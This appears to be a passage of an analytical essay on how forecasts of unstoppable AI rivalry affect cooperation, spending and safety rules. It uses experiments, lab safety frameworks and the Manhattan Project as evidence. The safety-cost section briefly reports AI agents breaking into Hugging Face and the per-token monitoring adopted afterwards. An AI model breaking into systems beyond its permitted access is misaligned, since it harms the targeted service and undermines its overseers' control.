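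Fischbacher and colleagues also found that most conditional cooperators gave a little less than the others did, and they used this to explain why cooperation usually declines when people play repeatedly. Suppose half of a large group gives 90% of what it expects the average to be and the other half gives nothing. If the cooperators expect an average of 10 tokens, they give 9 and the average is 4.5. If they then expect 4.5, the average falls to about 2, and in the next round to less than 1. This collapse happens even if nobody predicts it, and a pessimist who persuades the cooperators to expect 4.5 at the start only makes it happen one round sooner.

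### What players call the game

Words can also change how much people cooperate, even when the rules stay the same. *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) reports two experiments in which American college students and Israeli pilots played a repeated prisoner's dilemma called either the Wall Street Game or the Community Game. Players were far less likely to cooperate in the Wall Street Game, and most ended up with fewer points, according to the *Aaron Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024) from Mitchell Hamline, an American law school.

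Liberman and colleagues also asked people to predict how the players would behave. These predictors greatly underestimated the effect of the game's name, both in the first round and overall. They also could not tell from a player's reputation who would cooperate. If AI is similar, observers may put too much weight on which chief executive is the responsible one, and too little on whether all of them describe their work as a race.

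However, a game's name is not a forecast, and "Wall Street" may have made selfishness feel appropriate rather than led players to expect it from each other. Only a change in expectations would work through beliefs about rivals, as a fatalist claim does. The players also heard one name from the experimenter, while AI executives hear many descriptions of their industry from people they have reasons to distrust.

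### Known and unknown thresholds

Economists use collective-risk games to study dangers that arise only when a group does too little. In the usual form, which Milinski (2015) describes in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, players contribute money over several rounds towards a fixed target, and if the group falls short, everyone loses their remaining money with a known probability. Milinski used groups of 18, divided into six "countries" of three. Extortionate strategies, which roughly involve getting others to pay more than their share, came to dominate.

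In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested which kind of uncertainty harms cooperation most. They divided 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into 40 groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

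Ten groups knew both the loss and the threshold before contributing. For the others, a spinning wheel set the loss at €10 to €20, the threshold at 100 to 200 chips, or both, after the players had contributed.

| What was uncertain | Groups that avoided the loss | Average target proposed | Average chips contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 152 | 151 |
| Size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 149 | 156 |
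| Threshold | 0 of 10 | 166 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 167 | 80 |

When the threshold was known, 98% of players gave at least what they had pledged, and in each of the two groups that failed, a single player had broken a pledge. When the threshold was uncertain, players proposed higher targets, but at least three quarters of them gave less than they had pledged.

The payoffs explain most of this. Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and nine of the ten players give 15 each. The tenth can then prevent a €15 loss by spending €6 on 15 chips. Everyone can see that the others face the same choice, so they have good reason to trust each other. Uncertainty about the size of the loss hardly matters, because a loss between €10 and €20 is still worth €6 to prevent.

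Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group has bought all 100 of its cheap chips. One more chip costs €1. Its buyer gets back €0.05 and a one-percentage-point lower chance of disaster, which is worth another €0.15 to them. The buyer therefore loses €0.80, even though the chip is worth €2 to the group. Everyone would like somebody else to buy it, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

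By the same arithmetic, a selfish player would buy the extra chip if the loss were about €95, or if the loss stayed at €15 but the threshold lay within a range of about 16 chips. A leader who thinks that AI could kill everyone may therefore hold back without knowing exactly where the danger starts. A leader who expects serious but survivable harm needs to know this more precisely, so an insider's evidence about which capabilities make a model uncontrollable would do more to encourage restraint than another statement about how terrible the outcome could be.

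Governments can also create a clear threshold themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A country that stays outside such a treaty knows what it will lose, even if scientists can't say where the natural threshold lies.

Talking seems to help people persist when their group is falling behind its target. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that, in another collective-risk game, groups did better when members could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Communication helped cooperative players keep contributing as failure approached, but it didn't change how free riders behaved. The study compared groups with and without this kind of communication, so it doesn't show that a gloomy outlook helps as much as a hopeful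 one.

### What a gloomy message does

The largest experiment on gloomy messages concerns climate change. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group, which read a passage of literature. One intervention was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. Participants then reported their beliefs, their support for climate policies and whether they would share climate information on social media. Finally, they could do a tedious task, screening pages of numbers for certain combinations. The researchers paid for one tree for each page completed, up to eight.

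The gloomy message had different effects on different outcomes:

- Sharing: it raised willingness to share information by 12.1%, the largest effect of any intervention.
- Effort: it reduced the number of trees that people earned.
- Policy: it reduced support for climate policies among people who had doubts about climate change to begin with.

Fatigue may explain part of the second result. The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and people have limited patience for online surveys. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, while five other interventions now increased tree planting. Vivid descriptions of disaster may also have made planting a few trees seem futile. The experiment can't separate these explanations. A later analysis, *Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries*,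 used reports of helplessness, hope and six other emotions from 5,167 people in the gloomy condition. But they had all received the same message, so differences among them may reflect the people more than the message.

Hopeful messages had mixed effects. An exercise about the power of collective action strengthened belief in climate change, even among skeptics, and raised policy support among people who were already fairly convinced. But before the adjustment for time, no intervention got people to plant more trees than the control group did.

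If AI warnings work similarly, they will have their strongest effects on the outcomes that are easiest to see. The very large audience for Coxon's resignation thread fits the finding on sharing. The climate message was a warning, though, not a claim that action is useless. A fatalist claim of that kind might discourage effort more, but this experiment didn't test one.

Vlasceanu and colleagues report that, in a linked study, neither behavioral scientists nor the public could accurately predict how the interventions would affect behavior, so guesses about such effects deserve little confidence.

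### Messages about AI and its inevitability

Experiments with messages about AI have mostly measured opinions. In an early one, reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Americans were randomly assigned to read one of three short news articles or none. The first quoted a security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, and the third gave a similar warning from Stephen Hawking with an appeal to common humanity. The Musk article caused a 27% reduction in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The articles had no other clear effects, including on support for cooperation with China.

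I would not rely much on that result. The experiment tested the effects of three articles on two opinions, so one effect could be chance, and the Hawking article described the same danger without having the effect. More importantly for this question, all participants, including those who read no article, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment can't show how hearing about a race affects people.

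Other experiments suggest that some AI forecasts have little effect on the public. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, Anil Menon and a coauthor told Americans in March 2024 that experts expected job-threatening AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who read the nearer dates were not significantly more alarmed. Warnings about catastrophe appear to have more effect. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about AI's present harms.

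People who think an outcome is inevitable may also start finding reasons to like it, which psychologists call rationalization. An executive who distrusts a rival still wishes that both would stop, but one who has rationalized the race may no longer see much benefit in stopping. If the value of mutual restraint in the first assurance game falls from 4 to 3.5, the belief threshold rises from 2/3 to 4/5, so the executive would need more confidence in the rival before holding back.

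There is little evidence that pessimism about AI reduces cooperation. *When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, 2026) describes young people who experience AI as inevitable and overpowering, which can weaken their sense of power over the future. The paper calls this resignation, and people can be resigned to something they still dislike. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* reports experiments in the United States and Britain in which people who were told that AI replaces jobs expressed significantly less trust in democratic institutions. The researchers argue that telling people AI's path is not fixed could counteract this effect. If that works, it would favor conditional warnings over fatalistic ones.

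*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) suggests that people sometimes act as if a prediction were bound to come true. Its 1,305 participants faced versions of Newcomb's problem, in which they could take both a sure reward and an uncertain one, or give up the sure reward in the hope that an AI had predicted this and made the uncertain one larger. The prediction had already been made, so taking both would always pay more, but many participants gave up the sure reward when they believed that an AI had predicted their choice. They were deferring to a supposedly powerful predictor, and people may not defer in the same way to an insider who predicts a rival's behavior.

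None of these studies tested rationalization directly. Researchers could do so by telling some people that an AI race is certain to continue and others that it is only likely to, then measuring both their approval of the race and what they would give up to stop it.

A warning could also speed up a race without making anyone pessimistic. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, suggests that "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may get shortened to "superintelligence is coming" as it spreads, which would excite investors. The study presents this as a plausible mechanism but did not measure it.

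### Simulated AI races

Role-playing games look more like the real situation than anything above. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu, competing to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. A specialist interviewed the three lead facilitators about the patterns they remembered.

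The companies generally ended up racing each other. They emphasized safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Cooperation usually happened only when governments imposed it, through nationalization or public–private partnerships, and deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down. Losing blocs often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Good endings almost always required coordination between competitors.

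The game is useful for finding problems that a treaty would have to solve, such as model theft, which happened in nearly every session. But it is weak evidence about cause and effect, because the facilitators did not randomly assign some groups to hear pessimistic predictions and compare them with the rest. The findings also come from the memories of people who run the game and care about its message, and one purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. Its designers decided in advance which players would compete and what they could do, so the rules may be the reason players race.

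Role-players also act as they think a president or chief executive would. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players struggled to switch between playing a president of one party and a president of the other. A player who has read that Chinese leaders will never stop may portray them that way, which shows what the player expects rather than how those leaders would act.

Simulation games could produce better evidence. Researchers could run the same scenario with many groups and give half of them a briefing in which an insider says that no rival will ever slow down. Someone who doesn't know which groups received the briefing could then count the agreements. The result would still apply only to players, who lose nothing when their simulated company falls behind.

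### From students to boards and governments

The small stakes in laboratory games may matter less than they seem to. Oberholzer-Gee, Waldfogel and White (2003), in *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games*, studied a television game show in which two contestants separately chose "friend" or "foe". Playing foe never paid less than playing friend, but almost half of contestants played friend, and they did so about as often for more than $10,000 as for $200. Even these stakes are far smaller than those of a trillion-dollar stock listing, and contestants may have cooperated partly to impress viewers.

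Experts may also start with different beliefs from the public. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) found that American voters rate AI risks as more likely and more harmful than AI experts do, and favor slower development. Among the experts surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. An engineer who has never studied AI safety could therefore learn something from a warning, while a chief executive who has been giving similar warnings for years might learn nothing.

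At least one experiment has included AI researchers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked them to imagine working at a company whose largest model, they had come to believe, had subjective experience. About 54% of those who read the basic scenario supported the project, compared with 22% of those who read a version without safeguards. So a short text can change what AI researchers say they would support. But the question did not involve rivals, and because the project was imaginary, supporting or opposing it had no real consequences for them.

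Companies and governments also don't decide as individuals do. Boards answer to investors, and an executive who feels bound to match a rival's restraint can lose the job to one who doesn't. Competition may select for people who resemble the free riders in Zurich. Even if it doesn't, a larger group is more likely to include a free rider. At the students' rate of 30%, the chance of at least one is 83% among five companies and 51% between two governments. But companies and governments can write contracts, inspect each other and punish cheating, which the students couldn't do.

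These results don't apply equally well to companies and governments. Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold result probably applies best, because it follows from self-interest and arithmetic, and boards and finance ministries act on both. The Zurich result is less certain to apply, since it depends on a sense of fairness towards strangers that a company may not have towards a competitor. But a company in an assurance game would respond to its expectations for purely selfish reasons, so the effect could run in the same direction. The effects of labels and gloomy messages are the hardest to extend, because participants saw the message once and had little other information, whereas executives have years of experience with their rivals and governments have intelligence agencies.

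## How expectations about rivals reach spending and safety rules

An AI company that expects its rivals to race can respond by buying more computing power, hiring faster, releasing models sooner or relaxing its safety rules. Spending is the easiest of these to observe, because listed companies publish it. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft build data centers for their own AI and rent computing power to other developers. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put their combined capital spending at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% higher than a year earlier. The table shows how their forecasts for the whole of 2026 changed, in billions of dollars:

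| Date of forecast | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | Meta | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 200 | 175–185 | over 140 (estimate) | 115–135 | over 640 |
| July | 220 | 195–205 | 175 | 130–145 | 720–745 |
| October | 220 | 195–205 | 170 | 135–145 | 720–740 |

### How executives justify the spending

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expressed the fear of falling behind in September 2025, when he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate but that "the risk is higher on the other side" (Fortune, 2025). He worried about building too slowly if superintelligence turned out to be possible within three years. Ruth Porat, the president of Google's parent company Alphabet, said of long-term investment that "by the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*).

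But Porat also said that Alphabet was short of capacity because customers wanted more computing power. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence in Amazon's or Google's October earnings calls. Executives may prefer to talk to investors about customers, since sales are easier to verify than fears about a competitor. Still, strong demand could explain much of the spending even if nobody believed in a race.

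A simple bet shows how beliefs about rivals could enter a budget. Suppose that extra data centers cost $0.2 trillion and go to waste unless superintelligence arrives within three years, which the company thinks has probability q. If it does arrive, a company that didn't build loses L. Building makes sense if

qL > 0.2(1 − q)

The loss L depends on whether rivals race. Suppose it is $1.8 trillion if they race and take the market, and $0.3 trillion if they hold back too. If r is the probability that they race, the expected loss is 0.3 + 1.5r trillion dollars. A company that puts q at 25% should build if r is above 20%. A company that puts q at 10% would only break even by building if it were certain that its rivals would race, and otherwise should not build.

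With these invented numbers, a forecast that superintelligence is near raises spending more than a claim that rivals won't stop. The forecast raises q, and once q reaches 25%, even a company that fairly trusts its rivals builds. An insider who warns of an AI takeover within three years could therefore persuade a company to buy more chips without ever mentioning competitors.

### What investors reward

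Investors care about more than speed. Alphabet's shares fell more than 6% the day after it raised its spending forecast in July, Lake reported. In October they fell almost 13%, the company's worst trading day ever, although Google Cloud's revenue had more than doubled. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that Amazon's shares fell about 7% after its results, while Microsoft's rose about 4%. Alphabet and Amazon had missed analysts' expectations and Microsoft had beaten them, which probably mattered more than who was winning at AI. Alphabet's investors also feared that AI would take business from its search engine, so they may have wanted it both to compete harder and to spend less.

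Their opinions matter more as the companies run short of cash and need outside funding, which lenders can refuse. Fitzgerald calculated that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and capital spending, was $62 billion over the previous twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reported that infrastructure costs were forcing some of the big spenders to rely more on capital markets.

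Pessimism about rivals could make investors refuse funding more often. Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, argued in October that the American AI boom would probably end in massive losses as customers switched to cheaper Chinese models. Porat called it illogical to expect poor returns when demand exceeded capacity. But an investor who agreed with Wood would respond to a rival keeping up by giving American companies less money to compete, even though the same belief can push an executive to spend more.

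### Whether the September warnings changed spending

The midpoint of the combined spending forecasts barely moved between July and October, from $732.5 billion to $730 billion. Microsoft cut its forecast because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Meta raised only the bottom of its range, as companies often do late in the year, when they know more about what they will spend. Most of the year's increase came before Pachocki and Coxon spoke out in September.

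The companies expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks their combined total will likely reach a trillion dollars "barring some serious 'pacing'" of the market. But Alphabet told analysts that it *continued* to expect a significant increase, so at least its plan was not new.

The warnings may still have had an effect. Google alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, and public resignations do not cancel signed contracts. If the warnings changed minds in September, the change would appear first in decisions that companies had not yet made, such as orders for 2028, or in the private funding of OpenAI and Anthropic.

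Even a clear change would have several possible causes. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three days before Pachocki's essay, so a rival that ordered more chips that month might have been reacting to the model. Researchers could check the influence of customer demand by tracking order backlogs and the price of rented computing power. They could check the influence of cheap capital by looking at other industries that borrow heavily to build. They could then compare companies that face the same customers and interest rates but differ in how much they compete to build the most advanced models. If the frontier developers raised their spending plans by 12% and ordinary cloud companies raised theirs by 9%, beliefs about rivals could account for at most about three percentage points of the increase, and the new model could explain some or all of those points.

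Economists often use event studies to judge how news affects a company. They estimate how the company's shares normally move with the market, then look for an unusual move when the news arrives. Suppose a chipmaker's shares usually move 1.5% for every 1% move in the market. If the market falls 1% on the day of a warning and the chipmaker falls 4%, 2.5 percentage points of its fall are unexplained.

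This method works poorly for September 2026. Pachocki published his essay on a Sunday, and US markets were closed the next day for Labor Day. They reopened on Tuesday, September 8, the day Coxon resigned, so a study couldn't use that day's prices to separate the effects of the two statements. Neither Pachocki's nor Coxon's employer had publicly traded shares (OpenAI had delayed its offering), so a study would have to use the share prices of suppliers and partners.

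Share prices are hard to interpret because they also reflect expected profits. A chipmaker's shares should rise if investors expect a faster race and fall if they expect limits. The shares of companies that buy chips might do the reverse, and Alphabet's fell in July when it announced higher spending. Comparing buyers with sellers would therefore be more informative than studying either group alone. But even a perfect event study would show only what investors came to expect, and a board can relax a safety rule without any investor noticing.

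### What safety costs when rivals may not pay for it

Safety measures compete with other work for scarce chips and time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company introduced monitoring that examines every token, or fragment of text, and requires roughly 20% more computing. If a company has a fixed number of chips, a ten-week job then takes about twelve weeks. Executives will see the extra two weeks as a handicap if they expect rivals to skip such monitoring, but as a normal part of business if they expect rivals to adopt it.

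OpenAI made the monitoring mandatory for its most capable models without waiting for other companies. This suggests that a company in a race can sometimes adopt safety measures alone, although OpenAI was responding to its own embarrassing failure. The company has since argued that shared rules are necessary to keep cautious laboratories from falling behind, and said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), which it did not quantify.

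Safety staffing is harder to interpret. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A reorganization can hide a cut or look like one, so a count of safety staff would be weak evidence of what a company believes about its rivals.

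### Safety rules with exceptions for rivals

Written policies give better evidence, because some specify what a rival would have to do before the company relaxed its own safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability in areas such as biology and hacking. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI says it would halt development until it had specified those safeguards.

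A section on "marginal risk" makes an exception. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. The reasoning is that OpenAI's precautions achieve less once the danger is already loose in the world. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and may then make the change only if:

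- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support this claim.

A public prediction that rivals will cut corners can't meet these three conditions, because one of them requires confirmation that a rival already has. But the conditions don't apply when OpenAI's safety advisers decide whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. The advisers consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" in that decision, so a belief that competitors are careless could influence it without any formal exception. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can also act without the advisers.

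In May, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It announced a rewrite of the framework in August. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company was tightening its expectations while also complaining about the disadvantages of going first.

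Anthropic and Google DeepMind had written similar exceptions. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* said that the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, *or was about to pass*, a danger threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 said that some protections do little good unless the whole field adopts them, and that the company's adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

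| Policy | What could relax the safeguards | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A confirmed release or development by a rival without comparable safeguards | Announce it, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or being about to | Acknowledge the risk and argue for regulation |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers not adopting similar protections | No specific steps |

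The difference between "has" and "is about to" matters because OpenAI's clause applies only after an event, while Anthropic's old clause could apply on the basis of a forecast.

### How two exceptions could loosen each other

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic both score 80 on a 0-to-100 scale of safeguards, and both of those clauses are in force. Anthropic's leaders come to believe, wrongly, that OpenAI is about to release a dangerous model with safeguards of only 60, so they lower their own to 65 and release a model. OpenAI had planned to stay at 80, but it can now confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system with weaker safeguards, so it drops to 66, as its clause permits. As in Merton's bank run, the forecast was false when Anthropic's leaders acted on it, but their action left OpenAI much closer to 60 than to 80.

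The decline stops at 66 because OpenAI's clause requires it to stay more careful than its rival. If both companies had this clause and could measure each other accurately, they could not lower each other's safeguards step by step, since each would have to remain more careful than the other. Another developer would have to start the decline, and the developer with the weakest safeguards would determine how far it could go.

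The trouble is that companies can't see most of each other's safeguards. Suppose each underestimates the other's by 10% and sets its own 2 points above that estimate. The second company is at 80, the first thinks it is at 72 and moves to 74. The second then puts the first at about 67 and moves to 69. The next moves are to 64 and 59, and the process doesn't settle until both are at about 20. Each company believes at every step that it is the more responsible one. (OpenAI's promise to share information would help to correct the error, as would outside evaluators who could inspect both companies.)

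The rule against meaningfully increasing the overall risk doesn't necessarily prevent this either. If a company ignores any increase below half a percentage point and measures each one from the latest baseline, six increases of 0.4 points add 2.4 points of risk without any of them counting as meaningful.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's next policy shows that a belief about rivals can change a safety rule even without such a chain reaction. The company's original policy, published in September 2023, promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards couldn't keep up, whether or not other companies did the same. The third version, published in February 2026, dropped the company's unilateral commitments to pause.

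Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead, and that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models. Anthropic also used the race as a justification in its new policy, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research.

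Anthropic gave other reasons for the change. It said that tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company might not be able to achieve the strictest security measures without government help. These problems would have existed even if Anthropic had trusted every rival, so its belief about competitors explains only part of the change.

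The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and adds regular public reports on risk. Time reported that the policy also keeps a narrower promise to delay development if the company's leaders think both that Anthropic is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The promise therefore doesn't require a delay if they think a rival is ahead.

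The February change is probably the clearest case of a belief about rivals influencing a written rule, because Anthropic named that belief as a reason. It is much weaker evidence that insiders' public statements influenced the rule. Anthropic's executives watch competitors' releases, hire their staff and bid against them for chips, so they could have reached the same conclusion even if no insider had ever predicted failure. They may also have cited competition because it sounded more respectable than revenue. But publishing the reason was itself a public statement, and it gave any rival that had counted on Anthropic to stop first less reason to keep doing so.

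On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers cited the February decision. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

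Breaking a promise is supposed to damage a company's reputation, and the statement was part of that damage. It came nine months late, but while Anthropic was preparing its stock listing. If the damage is large enough, the next company to make a safety promise will be easier to believe. But a rival that reads the statement will see that even a company known for caution receives harsh public criticism, and might decide that a reputation for caution is not worth the effort.

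OpenAI's public position has also moved toward depending on what others do. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes pacing as a combination of collective action among laboratories and government measures that change incentives. This makes sense in an assurance game, but two companies that each promise to slow down once the other does can wait indefinitely without breaking their word. They need a date, a law or a shared test result that starts the slowdown for everyone at once.

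### The race to the top

In the same month, Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He says the company was founded on the idea that a careful developer could lower the risk from everyone's AI, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies could adopt its published safety techniques, its risk reports would help the public oversee AI, and its practices would attract staff and customers whom competitors also wanted.

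He describes how hiring does this. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they rejected. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In game theory terms, he is claiming that safety can be a strategic complement, meaning that one company's care gives its rivals a commercial reason to be careful.

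Some documents support this. OpenAI says in one footnote to its framework that its two main safety reports parallel Anthropic's updated policy, and in another that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Companies evidently borrow from each other's rules. But the hiring story rests on Amodei's own recollection, and he names no practice that spread this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates might praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give the other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits.

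Imitation can spread weaker rules as well. Anthropic's policy added an exception for rivals in October 2024, Google DeepMind's in February 2025 and OpenAI's in April 2025. The idea is fairly obvious, so the companies may have reached it independently. But if a leading company's good practices put pressure on the others, weakening those practices should relieve some of that pressure. OpenAI tightened its rules in August and September 2026, which shows that the others don't always follow a leader that weakens its rules, at least when they have had a frightening incident of their own.

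The larger objection is that the strategy speeds up AI development. Amodei concedes that it works better for a company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example therefore encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to compete on safety, which is a poor trade-off if even the best safety practices are still far from adequate. He also points to Amodei's admission that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

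Both could be right about the direction of each effect, so the result depends on the size of each. If Anthropic's example cuts the risk from every company's models by 20%, the strategy lowers the total risk only if the extra competition raises it by less than 25%. Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei points out that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead to act on its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does this but says that at other times it does not.

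Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Unlike the 2023 promise, which tied a pause to defined levels of capability and safeguards, this one depends on what the company's leaders believe, which rivals cannot check.

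### Whether warnings about AI created its builders

People who worry about AI have founded some of the companies that now race to build it. In 2015, when Google's DeepMind led the field, Sam Altman wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not" possible. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which quotes the message, says that Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman were deeply concerned about where AI was heading. They founded OpenAI that year.

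Altman's message is unusually good evidence about the step from belief to action, because he wrote that AI development was unstoppable and based a plan on that belief in the next sentence. He was fatalistic about AI but not about oversight, since he also said that the new organization would aggressively support all regulation. The message was private, and it does not show where he got the belief.

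The main evidence on that point is a remark Altman made on Twitter in February 2023. He credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that superhuman AI could kill everyone, with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman took part in that decision, so his account deserves some weight. But Yudkowsky is among OpenAI's fiercest critics, and Altman may have been needling him.

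Former OpenAI employees later founded Anthropic, again aiming to build AI more safely than others would. Each new laboratory gave the existing ones another competitor to worry about. In the earlier example of a company with a 2/3 threshold and rivals that are each 90% likely to hold back, a fourth rival lowers the company's confidence that all of them will hold back, from 73% to 66%, so it starts to race. If everyone were certain that the new laboratory would hold back, the figure would stay at 73%. Founders who hope to make the field safer therefore have to improve their rivals' conduct enough to offset the doubt their own laboratory adds.

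The warnings only partly explain the race. Google had already bought DeepMind, neural networks were improving quickly, and the potential profits would eventually have attracted other founders. Without the warnings, the race might have started later, with different people in charge and perhaps less interest in safety at the leading companies.

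## What forecasts of unstoppable rivalry did in earlier technology races

Like OpenAI's founders, some earlier scientists started building something they feared because they expected a rival to build it anyway. In August 1939 the physicists Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb, and scientists' fear of losing that race helped start the American program. Historians can often read records from both sides of races this old, so they can check whether the outcome was open when people predicted it, whether anyone believed and acted on the prediction, and whether those actions brought the outcome about.

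### The German bomb

Fear of Germany did not produce the Manhattan Project by itself. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield 2022) shows that serious funding came only after October 1941, more than two years after Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. By then scientists had better evidence that a bomb would work. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein 2015) points out that the Americans worried more about a German bomb as they became more convinced that they could build one themselves. Advances in physics therefore probably explain some of what looks like the effect of fear.

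The fear peaked in mid-1942. In June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American bombs would be ready. He had no access to intelligence about German work and assumed that the Germans were as capable as his own colleagues. The conclusion also suited him because he wanted the American program to go faster.

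In the same month, Germany decided against a crash program. Its armaments chief and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed the materials and workers elsewhere. German physicists had worried about an American bomb too, according to Plokhy in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. Similar fears accompanied an enormous program in the United States and a modest research project in Germany.

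The American program continued after its original reason, the fear of a German bomb, had faded. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that while doubts remained, "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that February that the United States was probably in a race, but by June he described the race in the past tense. In November, scientists following the Allied armies reported that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the Manhattan Project, the only scientist to do so for that reason.

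Groves may have been acting rationally. Suppose that facing a German bomb without one of their own would have been 500 times as bad for the Allies as the expense of finishing theirs. They should then have continued as long as the chance of a German bomb was above 0.2%, and no spy could have assured them that it was lower. A forecast can therefore keep a program going even when hardly anyone believes it, if the feared outcome is bad enough. An AI executive who thinks a rival's victory would be permanent could reason the same way.

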